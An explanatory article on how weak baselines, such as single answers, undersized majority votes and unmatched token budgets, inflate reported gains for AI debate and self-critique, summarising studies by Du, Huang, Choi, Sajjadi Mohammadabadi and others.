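# Weak baselines in evaluations of AI debate and critique

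## What a baseline is for, and the kinds used with debate and critique

AI debate and AI critique are methods in which language models argue with one another, or look for faults in their own work, before anyone accepts an answer. Some researchers use them to get more accurate answers. Others, working on AI safety, hope they will let people supervise systems whose work is too hard for a person to check unaided. In both cases, the evidence is that the method scored higher on a set of questions than some simpler condition, called the baseline. A weak baseline scores lower than a fair alternative would have, so it makes the method's lead look bigger than it is.

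Suppose three copies of a model debate a set of exam questions for two rounds and get 71% right, while one copy answering alone gets 62%. The nine-point gap could come from the argument, from any of several other differences, or from a mixture. The debate made about six model calls per question instead of one, so it had more separate attempts (samples) that might reach the right answer. It also involved far more text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE*, a proposal for evaluating systems built from several models, that both repeated sampling and longer written reasoning improve a lone model's accuracy. If one debater had a document that the lone model never saw, the debate also had new evidence. And the debate prompt may simply have been better, since an instruction to check the work carefully can help a model that has nobody to argue with.

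A baseline is meant to show what would have happened without the mechanism, the part of the method that supposedly causes the gain. If the mechanism is the exchange of arguments, the baseline should keep the model, the evidence, the number of attempts and the amount of text the same, and remove only the exchange. A single answer is a poor baseline for a debate that uses six model calls, because the other five calls would still be available without the debate.

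The phrase "debate helps" can mean that the whole package helps or that a particular part of it does. A company that now takes one answer per question and is considering a switch to debate needs to know about the package, and can reasonably compare 71 with 62 and check what debate would cost. The effect of a particular part matters to anyone who claims that models reason better by arguing, or who wants to build a safety method on that claim. Both questions are legitimate, but readers go wrong when they draw a conclusion about the part from an experiment that tested the package.

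### Peer debate, judged debate and self-critique

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two procedures that are both called "debate". In debate for answer generation, models revise their responses to improve a joint output. In debate for oversight, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that the judge might be unable to produce or verify alone.

Peer debate is used to generate answers. In the protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then sees the others' answers and is asked to update its own, and this step repeats. The main experiments used three copies and two rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) writes agent i's first answer as y(i,0) and its answer after T rounds of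 reading its neighbours' answers and revising as y(i,T). A vote over the final answers then determines the output. Because there is no judge, the fair baseline is another way of turning several calls to the same models into one answer. Du and colleagues found questions on which every copy started wrong and the debate still ended right, which a vote over the first answers could not achieve. But debate can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, and only the score over the whole set of questions shows which happens more often.

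*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced judged debate. Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, not every consideration in planning the trip.

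The relevant measure is the judge's accuracy, and the fair baselines are other ways of helping the same judge. A vote among the debaters would be unsuitable, because the worry behind the method is that people may be unable to tell when the strong models are right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as stand-ins for human judges and compared debate with direct question answering and consultancy. In direct question answering, the judge answers with no help from the stronger model. In consultancy, which they took from earlier experiments, one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong. They thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The small image experiment in the 2018 paper has a related problem. Debating agents revealed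 pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see very little of it, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The number of pixels stayed the same, so the gain can't come from more evidence, but it could come from better-chosen evidence, which a single helpful agent might also supply.

In self-critique, a model answers, looks for mistakes in its answer, and then revises it. Du and colleagues called this reflection and used it as a baseline for peer debate, so self-critique can be the method being tested in one experiment and the baseline in another. When it is the method being tested, the natural baseline is a fresh attempt at the question. A model that critiques and revises gets a second attempt, so a fair comparison gives the baseline model one too, with the same information about whether the first answer was wrong.

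### The baselines, from weakest control to strongest

The comparisons below are ordered roughly from least to most controlled, though a tightly controlled one can still be the wrong choice for a given claim.

A **trivial baseline** leaves out the method being tested. It might guess among the options, leave an answer unchanged, or let a judge decide without help. The comparison keeps the questions and scoring the same, and an unaided judge baseline also keeps the same judge, but nearly everything else can differ. Beating a trivial baseline shows that the method does something, and losing to one is a very bad result for the method.

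A **single-pass baseline** is one answer from one model call, usually with chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). A careful experimenter uses the same model and, as far as possible, the same instructions as in the debate. But this does not control for the number of attempts or the amount of text, which is why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi holds that a lead over this baseline cannot separate the effect of communication from that of repeated sampling or extra computation. The baseline may still be enough to answer the question about the package.

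A **majority vote** baseline, also called self-consistency, takes several answers from a model, each produced without seeing the others, and picks the most frequent one. With as many voters as debaters, both methods get the same number of first attempts, but the debate keeps the advantage of the extra reading and writing in its later rounds. Voting needs answers that can be counted, which rules out essays and most computer programs. For free-form work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends adding one call in which the model reads all the independent drafts and writes a final version from them.

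**Budget-matched baseline.** Here the simpler method gets the same amount of a named resource as the debate, such as tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), calls or money. Everything unnamed stays free, and the choice of resource makes a real difference. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments five copies of a model debated for three rounds, which makes fifteen calls. Because each debater had to read the others' messages, the tokens came to about 22 separate answers' worth. A vote of fifteen and a vote of 22 are both matched to that debate, each in its own currency. One can also draw a sampling curve, which plots the accuracy of a majority vote against the tokens it uses, and read off the vote's accuracy at the debate's cost. (The accounting has complications of its own, which come up with multi-agent systems.)

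A **placebo condition**, as in a drug trial, keeps the form of the treatment but removes the supposedly active content. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates in which each message from a peer was replaced with a message about some other question, cut or repeated to the same number of characters. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the real debate scored 0.567 and the placebo debate 0.550, a difference of about four questions. On a smaller scale, Qian replaced a peer's argument with neutral filler of equal length to see how much the argument itself influenced a model. A placebo holds the number of messages and their rough length constant while the content varies. Unlike most drug placebos, however, irrelevant text can do harm by confusing a model. A debate may then beat its placebo because the placebo lowered the score, so it's wise to run a condition with no messages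 as well.

In machine learning, an **ablation** is the same method with one part removed, along with anything that part brought with it. Choi and colleagues took a majority vote on the debaters' first answers, which amounts to a debate with no rounds of discussion (T = 0). This ablation has the advantage that both conditions share the same first answers. But removing the rounds also removes their computation, so if the full debate did better, either the arguments or the extra computation could be the reason. An ablation can also remove only part of what debaters exchange. Qian describes an experiment by Hao and colleagues in which models saw either their peers' positions alone or the positions with the full reasoning. A difference between those conditions would point to the effect of the reasoning, since models in both could be swayed by knowing what their peers think.

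### Why voting alone raises accuracy

The majority vote matters so much in what follows that it deserves a calculation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability 0.7. Ask it three times, independently. All three answers are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases:

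0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three voters each answer a two-option question independently and are right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, a gain of 8.4 points without any debate. Five voters would reach 83.7%. In the invented example, where accuracy starts at 62%, three independent votes would raise it to 67.7%. That gain of 5.7 points is well over half of the nine points that seemed to come from debate.

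With two options, voting lowers accuracy unless the model is right more than half the time. With more options, voting can help even when the model is right less often than that. Choi and colleagues proved that, with identical and independent voters, the chance of a correct result approaches certainty as voters are added, so long as the right answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well below a half. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites the work of Wang and colleagues on self-consistency, where voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 17.9 points with no new training.

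All this depends on the votes being independent. If a model always gets the same 70 questions in a hundred right and the other 30 wrong, a single answer scores 0.7, and so does a majority vote over any number of answers. In a milder and more realistic case, the model is right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, which averages 0.7. Three votes raise accuracy on the easy half to 0.993 but lower it on the hard half to 0.425, for an average of 0.709. The gain is less than one point, compared with 8.4 points when the votes are independent.

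*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. For N votes, each right with probability p, and an average correlation ρ between one vote being right and another being right, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If ρ is zero, the variance falls towards zero as N grows, and the share of correct votes approaches p. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is about 0.3, so the share of correct votes varies as much with an unlimited number of voters as it would with about three independent ones.

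Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models overlapped more in their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When a panel mixes models, its best member should therefore also be a baseline. Debate could do better than a vote if argument can expose shared mistakes, but debaters start with the same shared mistakes as voters.

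### Weak baselines in other fields

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, had this problem long before researchers made language models debate. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reviewed a decade of published results on the shared test collections of TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same material. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant, but their baselines were often worse than the median system originally entered at TREC. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 108 publications and noted that one freely available search engine beat all but four of the results published on the TREC 7 collection since that engine's release in 2005. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity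 and Weak Baselines*, disagreed with readers who had concluded that search had not improved at all. Among experiments with short queries, some had beaten the TREC record, and on two collections most had. But their own tests, which added newer techniques to a range of search systems, made the complaint about baselines more serious. A significant gain over a weak system poorly predicted whether the same technique would help a strong one, and sometimes the technique made the strong system worse.

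McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found much the same in physics, where researchers train neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. They set two rules for a fair comparison. The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also go faster by being less precise, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. They judged efficiency themselves, and their review covers only equations related to fluids, so the percentage may not carry over to other subjects. Their re-runs are harder to dispute. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method won seven. The neural network kept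 its lead in the other three, but in one of them its reported thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold.

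## Peer debate compared with one answer and with a vote

When Du and colleagues introduced their debate protocol in 2023, it beat both a single answer and a majority vote. But their vote counted only three answers, fewer than the debate generated. When later researchers gave the vote as many answers as the debate, or read the answers more carefully, the debate's lead over the vote mostly disappeared. Its lead over a single answer has held up better.

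### The original protocol and its gains

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. They gave each maths problem to three copies of the model, and each copy wrote out its reasoning before answering. Before each revision, a copy received the original problem again and the other two solutions in full. By the end the copies almost always gave the same answer, which became the output. In one example, two copies had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy's first answer was 595, which is correct. The other guessed the number of rubies by trial and error and first answered 225. It changed its answer to 560 after receiving the other's solution, and to 595 after another exchange.

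On 100 arithmetic problems, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate was right 81.8% of the time. On 100 GSM8K problems, the figures were 77% and 85%. The debate also did better than a single answer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (63.9% for a single answer and 71.1% for the debate), and on facts in short biographies of computer scientists (66.0% and 73.8%).

The vote of three scored 69% on arithmetic and 81% on GSM8K. Debate beat the vote by 12.8 points on arithmetic and by four problems in a hundred on GSM8K, where each score had a standard error of about four points. Du and colleagues wrote that they reported no vote for MMLU or the biographies because the individual responses were hard to compare. That's true of biographies, but MMLU answers are letters, which are easy to count.

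The vote also used fewer answers than the debate. Three copies that answer and then revise once produce six answers, or nine if they revise twice.

### Giving the vote as many answers as the debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same version of the model and the same prompts. They used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100, and took the vote over as many answers as the debate used. Most of their paper is about self-critique, which is covered in its own section below.

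| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, by more than six points. It beat a vote of three answers, the original baseline, by less than one point. When the debate and the vote each used nine answers, the debate scored 5.2 points lower, a difference of about 69 problems. The second exchange did not improve the debate's score, while adding three more answers raised the vote's score by 2.9 points.

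Matching the number of answers favors debate, if anything, because it doesn't count the text that debaters read. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as another way to find the answer that several attempts agree on, with the models doing the counting. Their comparison covers one model and one kind of problem, so it can't show how general the result is.

### A vote taken inside the debate

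Choi and colleagues tested more widely and counted the votes differently. They ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, both small open-weight models. They used seven question sets: arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, two on common sense, and one on choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds. In some, every copy read every other copy's answer. In others, each copy read only a few neighbours' answers, or a central copy gathered the answers and wrote the update.

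Their baseline was a vote on the debaters' own first answers, so the debate started from the same answers and added more rounds. A win for the debate would have been ambiguous, as explained above, but a loss must mean that the later rounds made the group's answer worse despite the extra computation.

On average it lost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over all 14 combinations of model and question set, using the two-round debates in which everyone read everyone. A single run scored 0.670, the vote of five 0.747 and the debate 0.715. The debate's apparent gain splits into two parts:

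debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

Taking a vote among five answers gained 7.6 percentage points over a single run, and the discussion then lost 3.1 of them, leaving a net gain of 4.5 points (calculated before rounding the averages). Someone who compared debate only with the single run would credit debate with that 4.5-point gain. Longer debates of the same kind did worse still on average, and debates with a central copy usually scored below a single run.

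The results vary a lot around the average, however. Much of the loss comes from arithmetic, where Qwen got 99 of the 100 problems right with a vote and 76 with debate. Without arithmetic, debate's average loss falls from 3.1 points to 1.2, and for Qwen alone debate is 0.2 points ahead. Over the 14 combinations, debate beat the vote six times, tied once and lost seven times. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the question sets, one round of debate and a vote never differed by more than a point. These results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it does harm, except on arithmetic.

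Choi and colleagues also found that the result can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from a model's response. They told each copy to end with its answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K with Qwen, the debate then scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used, the debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%, barely more than the 66.2% of a single answer. The extraction method alone turned a 5.3-point loss for debate into an 8.3-point lead. The vote was also hardly better than a single answer in the original arithmetic experiment. The cause may not have been the same there, but the similarity is a reason to be careful with the 12.8-point lead.

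### Why reading other answers might not help

Choi and colleagues also argued mathematically that debate alone should not be expected to make the debaters more accurate.

Suppose three copies of a model debate a question with two possible answers. Each copy has a bag containing three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. Every copy then receives all three answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its bag for each one. Each bag now holds eight balls, and the new belief depends on how many of the three answers were right.

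| Right answers out of three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Weighting each new belief by its probability gives

0.162 + 0.270 + 0.144 + 0.024 = 0.600

The belief goes up or down in any particular debate, but on average it stays at 0.6. The copies are right 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the new balls are right too, and the mixture in the bag stays the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. More rounds don't help, because the same reasoning applies to each one.

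The theorem is about what each debater believes, but the debate's output is a vote, so we also need to compare votes before and after the exchange. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, and a vote after one exchange is right with probability 0.642. The second vote is slightly less accurate because the same first answers influence all three copies. This makes their errors more correlated, which reduces the benefit of voting.

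The proof requires that the copies a debater reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the debater. This is true when identical copies all read one another, or when each copy rereads only its own answer. It can fail when copies in a line or ring read only their neighbours, though such debates still came close to a martingale in the paper's measurements. If the debaters are different models that all read one another, the result can still hold for the group's pooled belief, provided that every model starts with the same total number of balls.

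The most important assumption is that a copy adds one ball to its bag for each answer it reads, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. People who expect debate to work expect sound arguments to persuade more than faulty ones. If that is right, right answers add more balls than wrong ones, and belief drifts towards the truth. The theorem therefore describes debates in which arguments have no effect beyond the answers they support, and only experiments can show whether real debates are like that.

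As evidence, Choi and colleagues showed that the average accuracy of individual debaters changed little from round to round on most question sets. But their figures seem to start after the first exchange. Qwen's first figure is 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for a single run, and 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1%. If the figures do start after the first exchange, that exchange made individual copies of Qwen much worse at maths, which the model with the bags can't explain, and accuracy levelled off only afterwards.

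They also measured how much accuracy would improve if debate moved the copies towards correct answers. In one variant, they used the answer key to freeze a copy's answer as soon as it was right. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic in five-round debates from 50.0% to 68.3%. Because there is no answer key in practice, they also tried having a copy keep its answer if it agreed with the majority. This raised Qwen's average in two-round debates from 73.3% to about 76%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

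### Newer tests on small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models because the strongest ones get nearly all of the benchmark questions right, which leaves debate little to improve. In each debate, three copies of a model each answered once per round for three rounds, giving nine answers. The baseline was a vote on nine independent answers from the same model.

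| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The arithmetic set left little room for improvement. On the other three sets, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points. It was level with the vote of nine except on CommonsenseQA, where it lost by 2.3 points. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because each copy had to process the others' work.

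When a copy changed its answer during the exchanges, it corrected a mistake about twice as often as it abandoned a right answer (7.6% of cases against 4.0%), which is not what the martingale argument predicts. In a separate test with ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat up to five. The first round involves no exchange, so 84.6% is the score of a vote on the first answers, and these debates beat that vote. But that vote doesn't use the calls the debate makes in later rounds. In the main experiment, a vote that used the later calls for fresh answers did at least as well as the debate.

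Ferreira and colleagues also found an implementation error that had made debate look worse than it was. A debate's transcript grows with every round, and for five models that produce very long reasoning, it filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle. The models then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. Debate was initially 1.8 points behind the vote in the affected comparison, but the gap shrank to less than a tenth of a point after the researchers enlarged the window and repeated the runs.

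Comparing debate with a vote can't show which part of the discussion failed, because a vote removes all of it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the chance to revise from the content of other copies' arguments. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, running each as a team of ten copies for three rounds. In debate, each copy saw its nine peers' answers and reasoning before revising. In isolated self-correction, each copy received the same kind of instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A further control supplied reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction and was no more accurate in any setting.

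This suggests that the peers' arguments contributed nothing useful in these debates, though it doesn't show that self-correction improves on a first answer. The debaters also saw little of one another's reasoning, because the researchers cut each explanation to about 140 tokens. In the worst setting, the final vote was wrong on 32.3% of questions even though at least one copy had produced the right answer. The researchers interpret these as correct answers that the team discarded, but some may have been lucky guesses, since ten independent random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

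A single answer can be a stronger baseline than a vote. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited a single answer, a vote of three and a debate between two copies of a model to 960 generated tokens each per question. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. Debate beat both baselines in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% against 40.3% for the vote and 39.7% for a single answer. With Ministral on GSM8K, debate scored 79.3%, the vote 74.7% and a single answer 90.7%. If the vote had been the only baseline, debate would have appeared to help by 4.6 points, although it scored 11.4 points below a single answer. The answers in the vote were sampled with more randomness than the single answer,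 and the researchers suspect that this caused arithmetic errors.

The same experiment offers some support for the idea that debate can expose mistakes the voters share. On MuSiQue with Llama, the debate was right on 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 37 that the vote got right. In 17 of the 47, all three voters had given the same wrong answer, and more votes from the same model would probably not have corrected many of these. But debate also overturned 18 unanimous votes that were right, so it gained nothing overall on questions where the voters agreed. The abstract says that the vote was unanimous in 66% of the cases where debate corrected it, but for Llama the paper's breakdown gives that share only if two-to-one splits are included.

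### Debates between different models

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Debate might do better when the participants know different things. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 GSM8K problems with ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two debating each other solved 17. The baselines were each model alone, and 20 problems are too few to conclude much.

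The best-known case for mixing models is *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), by Zhang, Cui and colleagues. They objected that researchers often compare new debate methods only with direct prompting of one model. They found that debate among copies of one model doesn't reliably beat single-agent methods, and recommended mixed teams instead. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2024), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues also found that debate did no better than the more advanced single-agent methods, and that its results depended heavily on the settings. They reported the best and the median score over many settings. The median is the safer guide, because the best score overstates the performance of any method that had many settings to choose from. In a wider audit that included both papers' results, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate-based systems were ahead of baselines that sampled several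 answers in 19% of the comparisons from Zhang and colleagues and 21% of those from Smit and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues did not match tokens or cost across methods, so their results don't show whether a mixed team needs to debate or could do as well by voting.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Each team's vote used nine independent answers, three from each member. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and a repeat on a second set of problems gave nearly the same gap. In larger teams, with four different models and five debaters, debate scored the same as voting. Mixing models helped weak teams. In 19 cases a team's debate beat its best member by at least ten points, but in those cases a vote of the same models gained more (16.4 points on average, against 13.5). For these small models, the advantage came from having different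 models on the team, and a vote was enough to get it.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, defended debate by arguing that the usual protocols give debaters the wrong goal. A debater told to win will mislead, and one told to agree will give up useful objections. Their own protocol asks two different models to add missing evidence and concede good points, after which a judge model decides. The task was to detect mistakes in another model's responses, and the main baseline was the better of the two debaters working alone, which is harder to beat than the average debater. Averaged over six pairs of models, only their protocol beat that baseline. Competitive debate fell 14 to 45 points below it on four of the pairs. They also report that their protocol beat self-consistency and voting with the same number of tokens.

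This result is the most favourable one here for debate against a strong baseline, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging arguments. The protocol also includes a check of the debaters' quotations against the source text and an instruction to look for flaws in their own claims. Both could be applied to a single model, and using that as the baseline would show how much the second debater adds. Chen and colleagues also scored performance with F2, which gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. If half of the responses contained a mistake, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.83.

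## Matching the budget of a multi-agent system

Counting answers is one way to match the budgets of a vote and a debate, but it leaves out the computation debaters use to read each other's work. The same problem arises in any multi-agent system, where several model calls, often with different roles, pass messages to one another. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI agents that matter*, argued that evaluations of such systems must control for cost. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, they found that simple baselines could match complex designs on a code-writing benchmark and cost less. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared debate with voting under token budgets in *Reasoning in token economies*. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, cite that paper and later ones for the finding that many elaborate strategies stop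 beating simpler ones once the budgets match.

### What "the same budget" can mean

Suppose a question and its instructions take up 400 tokens and an answer takes up 600, so one separate answer uses 1,000 tokens. Three copies of a model debate for two rounds, counting their independent first answers as the first round. Each of the six calls reads the question and writes an answer, which uses 6,000 tokens in total. In the second round, each copy also reads the other two copies' answers, and these six readings of 600 tokens add 3,600. The debate therefore uses 9,600 tokens, the same number as 9.6 separate answers.

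Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general formula for k, the number of separate answers that use as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of debaters and T is the number of rounds, so KT is the number of calls. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, K debaters read K − 1 messages each. The ratio r converts those messages into answers. It is the length of one answer divided by the length of the prompt and answer together, here 600/1,000 = 0.6. In the example,

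k = 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 9.6

The amount of text read grows roughly with the square of the number of debaters. With five debaters, three rounds and the same r, the fifteen calls use as many tokens as 39 separate answers. The formula also assumes that debaters read only the others' latest messages. If each debater in the small example also rereads its own first answer, k rises from 9.6 to 11.4. It's safer to measure the tokens than to calculate them from the design.

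Other resources give the vote a different number of answers:

| Resource | Used by the debate | Vote with the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 6 | 6 answers |
| Generated tokens | 3,600 | 6 answers |
| Total tokens | 9,600 | 9.6 answers |
| Money, if a generated token costs five times as much as a token read | 24,000 units | 7.1 answers |
| Elapsed time, if the calls in a round run side by side | 2 calls in a row | any number of answers |

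Votes don't depend on one another, which explains the odd-looking last row. With enough hardware, a hundred votes take about as long as one, while the debaters have to wait for each other's first answers.

Some models also write out private reasoning before they answer. A budget of thinking tokens counts only this reasoning, not the prompt or the final answer. This budget suits another baseline, in which one model uses as many thinking tokens as all the debaters combined.

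Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. These can't sensibly be added into one score, so experimenters need to compare them separately and choose which to match before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever resource made their preferred method win. Tools are easy to forget, but if the debaters can run code and the voters can't, equal token counts don't make the comparison fair.

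### What an unequal comparison can show

Exact matching can be impossible, as when the debate's budget equals 9.6 answers and the baseline is a vote over whole answers, but it is often unnecessary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a directional rule. If a baseline uses no more of the chosen resource than the debate and scores at least as high, it rules out a gain from debating at that budget. To support a gain, the debate has to beat a baseline that used at least as much of the resource.

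If a vote of three answers is as accurate as the debate that uses 9.6 answers' worth of tokens, the vote is the better method, because it uses less than a third of the tokens. If the debate beats the vote of three, the comparison is inconclusive, because a larger vote might have done so too. Beating a vote of ten would be evidence of a gain. Losing to a vote of twenty would be inconclusive, because that vote uses about twice as many tokens as the debate.

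By this rule, Du and colleagues' result on GSM8K couldn't show that debate improves on voting, because they compared it with a vote of three. Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote of nine, and their result ruled out a gain over voting for that model on those problems.

However, beating a vote of ten only shows an improvement over voting, since a single model might use the tokens better in some other way. The rule also applies to true accuracies, which an experiment only estimates, so a one-point difference on a few hundred questions doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

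### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 356 of them, a baseline that used no more of the resource did at least as well. In 51, the multi-agent system beat a baseline that used at least as much of it. The other 109 were undetermined.

Five of the studies reported both a single-pass baseline and a sampled one, such as a majority vote. Across 318 such pairs, the multi-agent system beat the single pass 123 times, but in 53 of those cases (43%) it tied or lost to the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass were larger than sampling error would explain, under the audit's main assumption about how much two methods overlap in the questions they get right. The other 38 could have been due to chance.

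Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower. They scored no higher than the baseline in 74% of the comparisons. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against baselines with a named resource held equal, but the second figure comes from just two studies.

These averages shouldn't be taken as estimates for the whole literature. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol, and six of the nine set out to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically. One paper, by Zhang and colleagues, supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The statistical model predicts anything from a clear loss to a modest gain for another study of the same kind, so one more positive result would not be surprising. The audit is also a recent single-author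 preprint, and the numbers extracted from the papers were not all checked by hand. It is good evidence that the choice of baseline often decides which method comes out ahead, but much weaker evidence about the size of a typical loss.

### Debate against a sampling curve

In a direct test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared the earlier MMLU-Pro debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a sampling curve built from votes over one to sixteen answers. The test also included mixture-of-agents, a method in which several model calls produce drafts, further calls take all the drafts as input and produce improved ones, and a last call combines these into one answer.

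| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Sampling curve at sixteen answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |

The debate beat a single answer by almost 16 points and fell 1.5 points below the sampling curve. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, which excludes a large advantage for debate over voting but not a small advantage or a fairly serious loss. Debate used 1.4 times as many tokens as the largest vote, so comparing them at equal token use meant extending the curve past its last point. Extending the vote to 24 answers widened the gap to 2.6 points.

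The single answer was also a weak baseline because it lacked a readable result more often than the debate's calls did. About 16% of single answers contained no result that the scoring program could read, and nearly as many ran into the length limit. The program marked these wrong. Only about 4% of the debate's calls had the same problem, and four other debaters could make up for a failed call. This difference accounts for some of the debate's 16-point lead.

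A vote on the five debaters' first answers would have scored 0.8 points less than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens. The discussion also made the group's agreement less informative. After it, all five debaters gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. These results come from one small model, and stronger models may behave differently.

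### Equal thinking and equal steps

Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens. They have a theoretical reason to expect a lone model to do well. Let C be everything the lone model can see, including its own reasoning so far, let M be the messages that agents write from C and pass on, and let Y be the right answer. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

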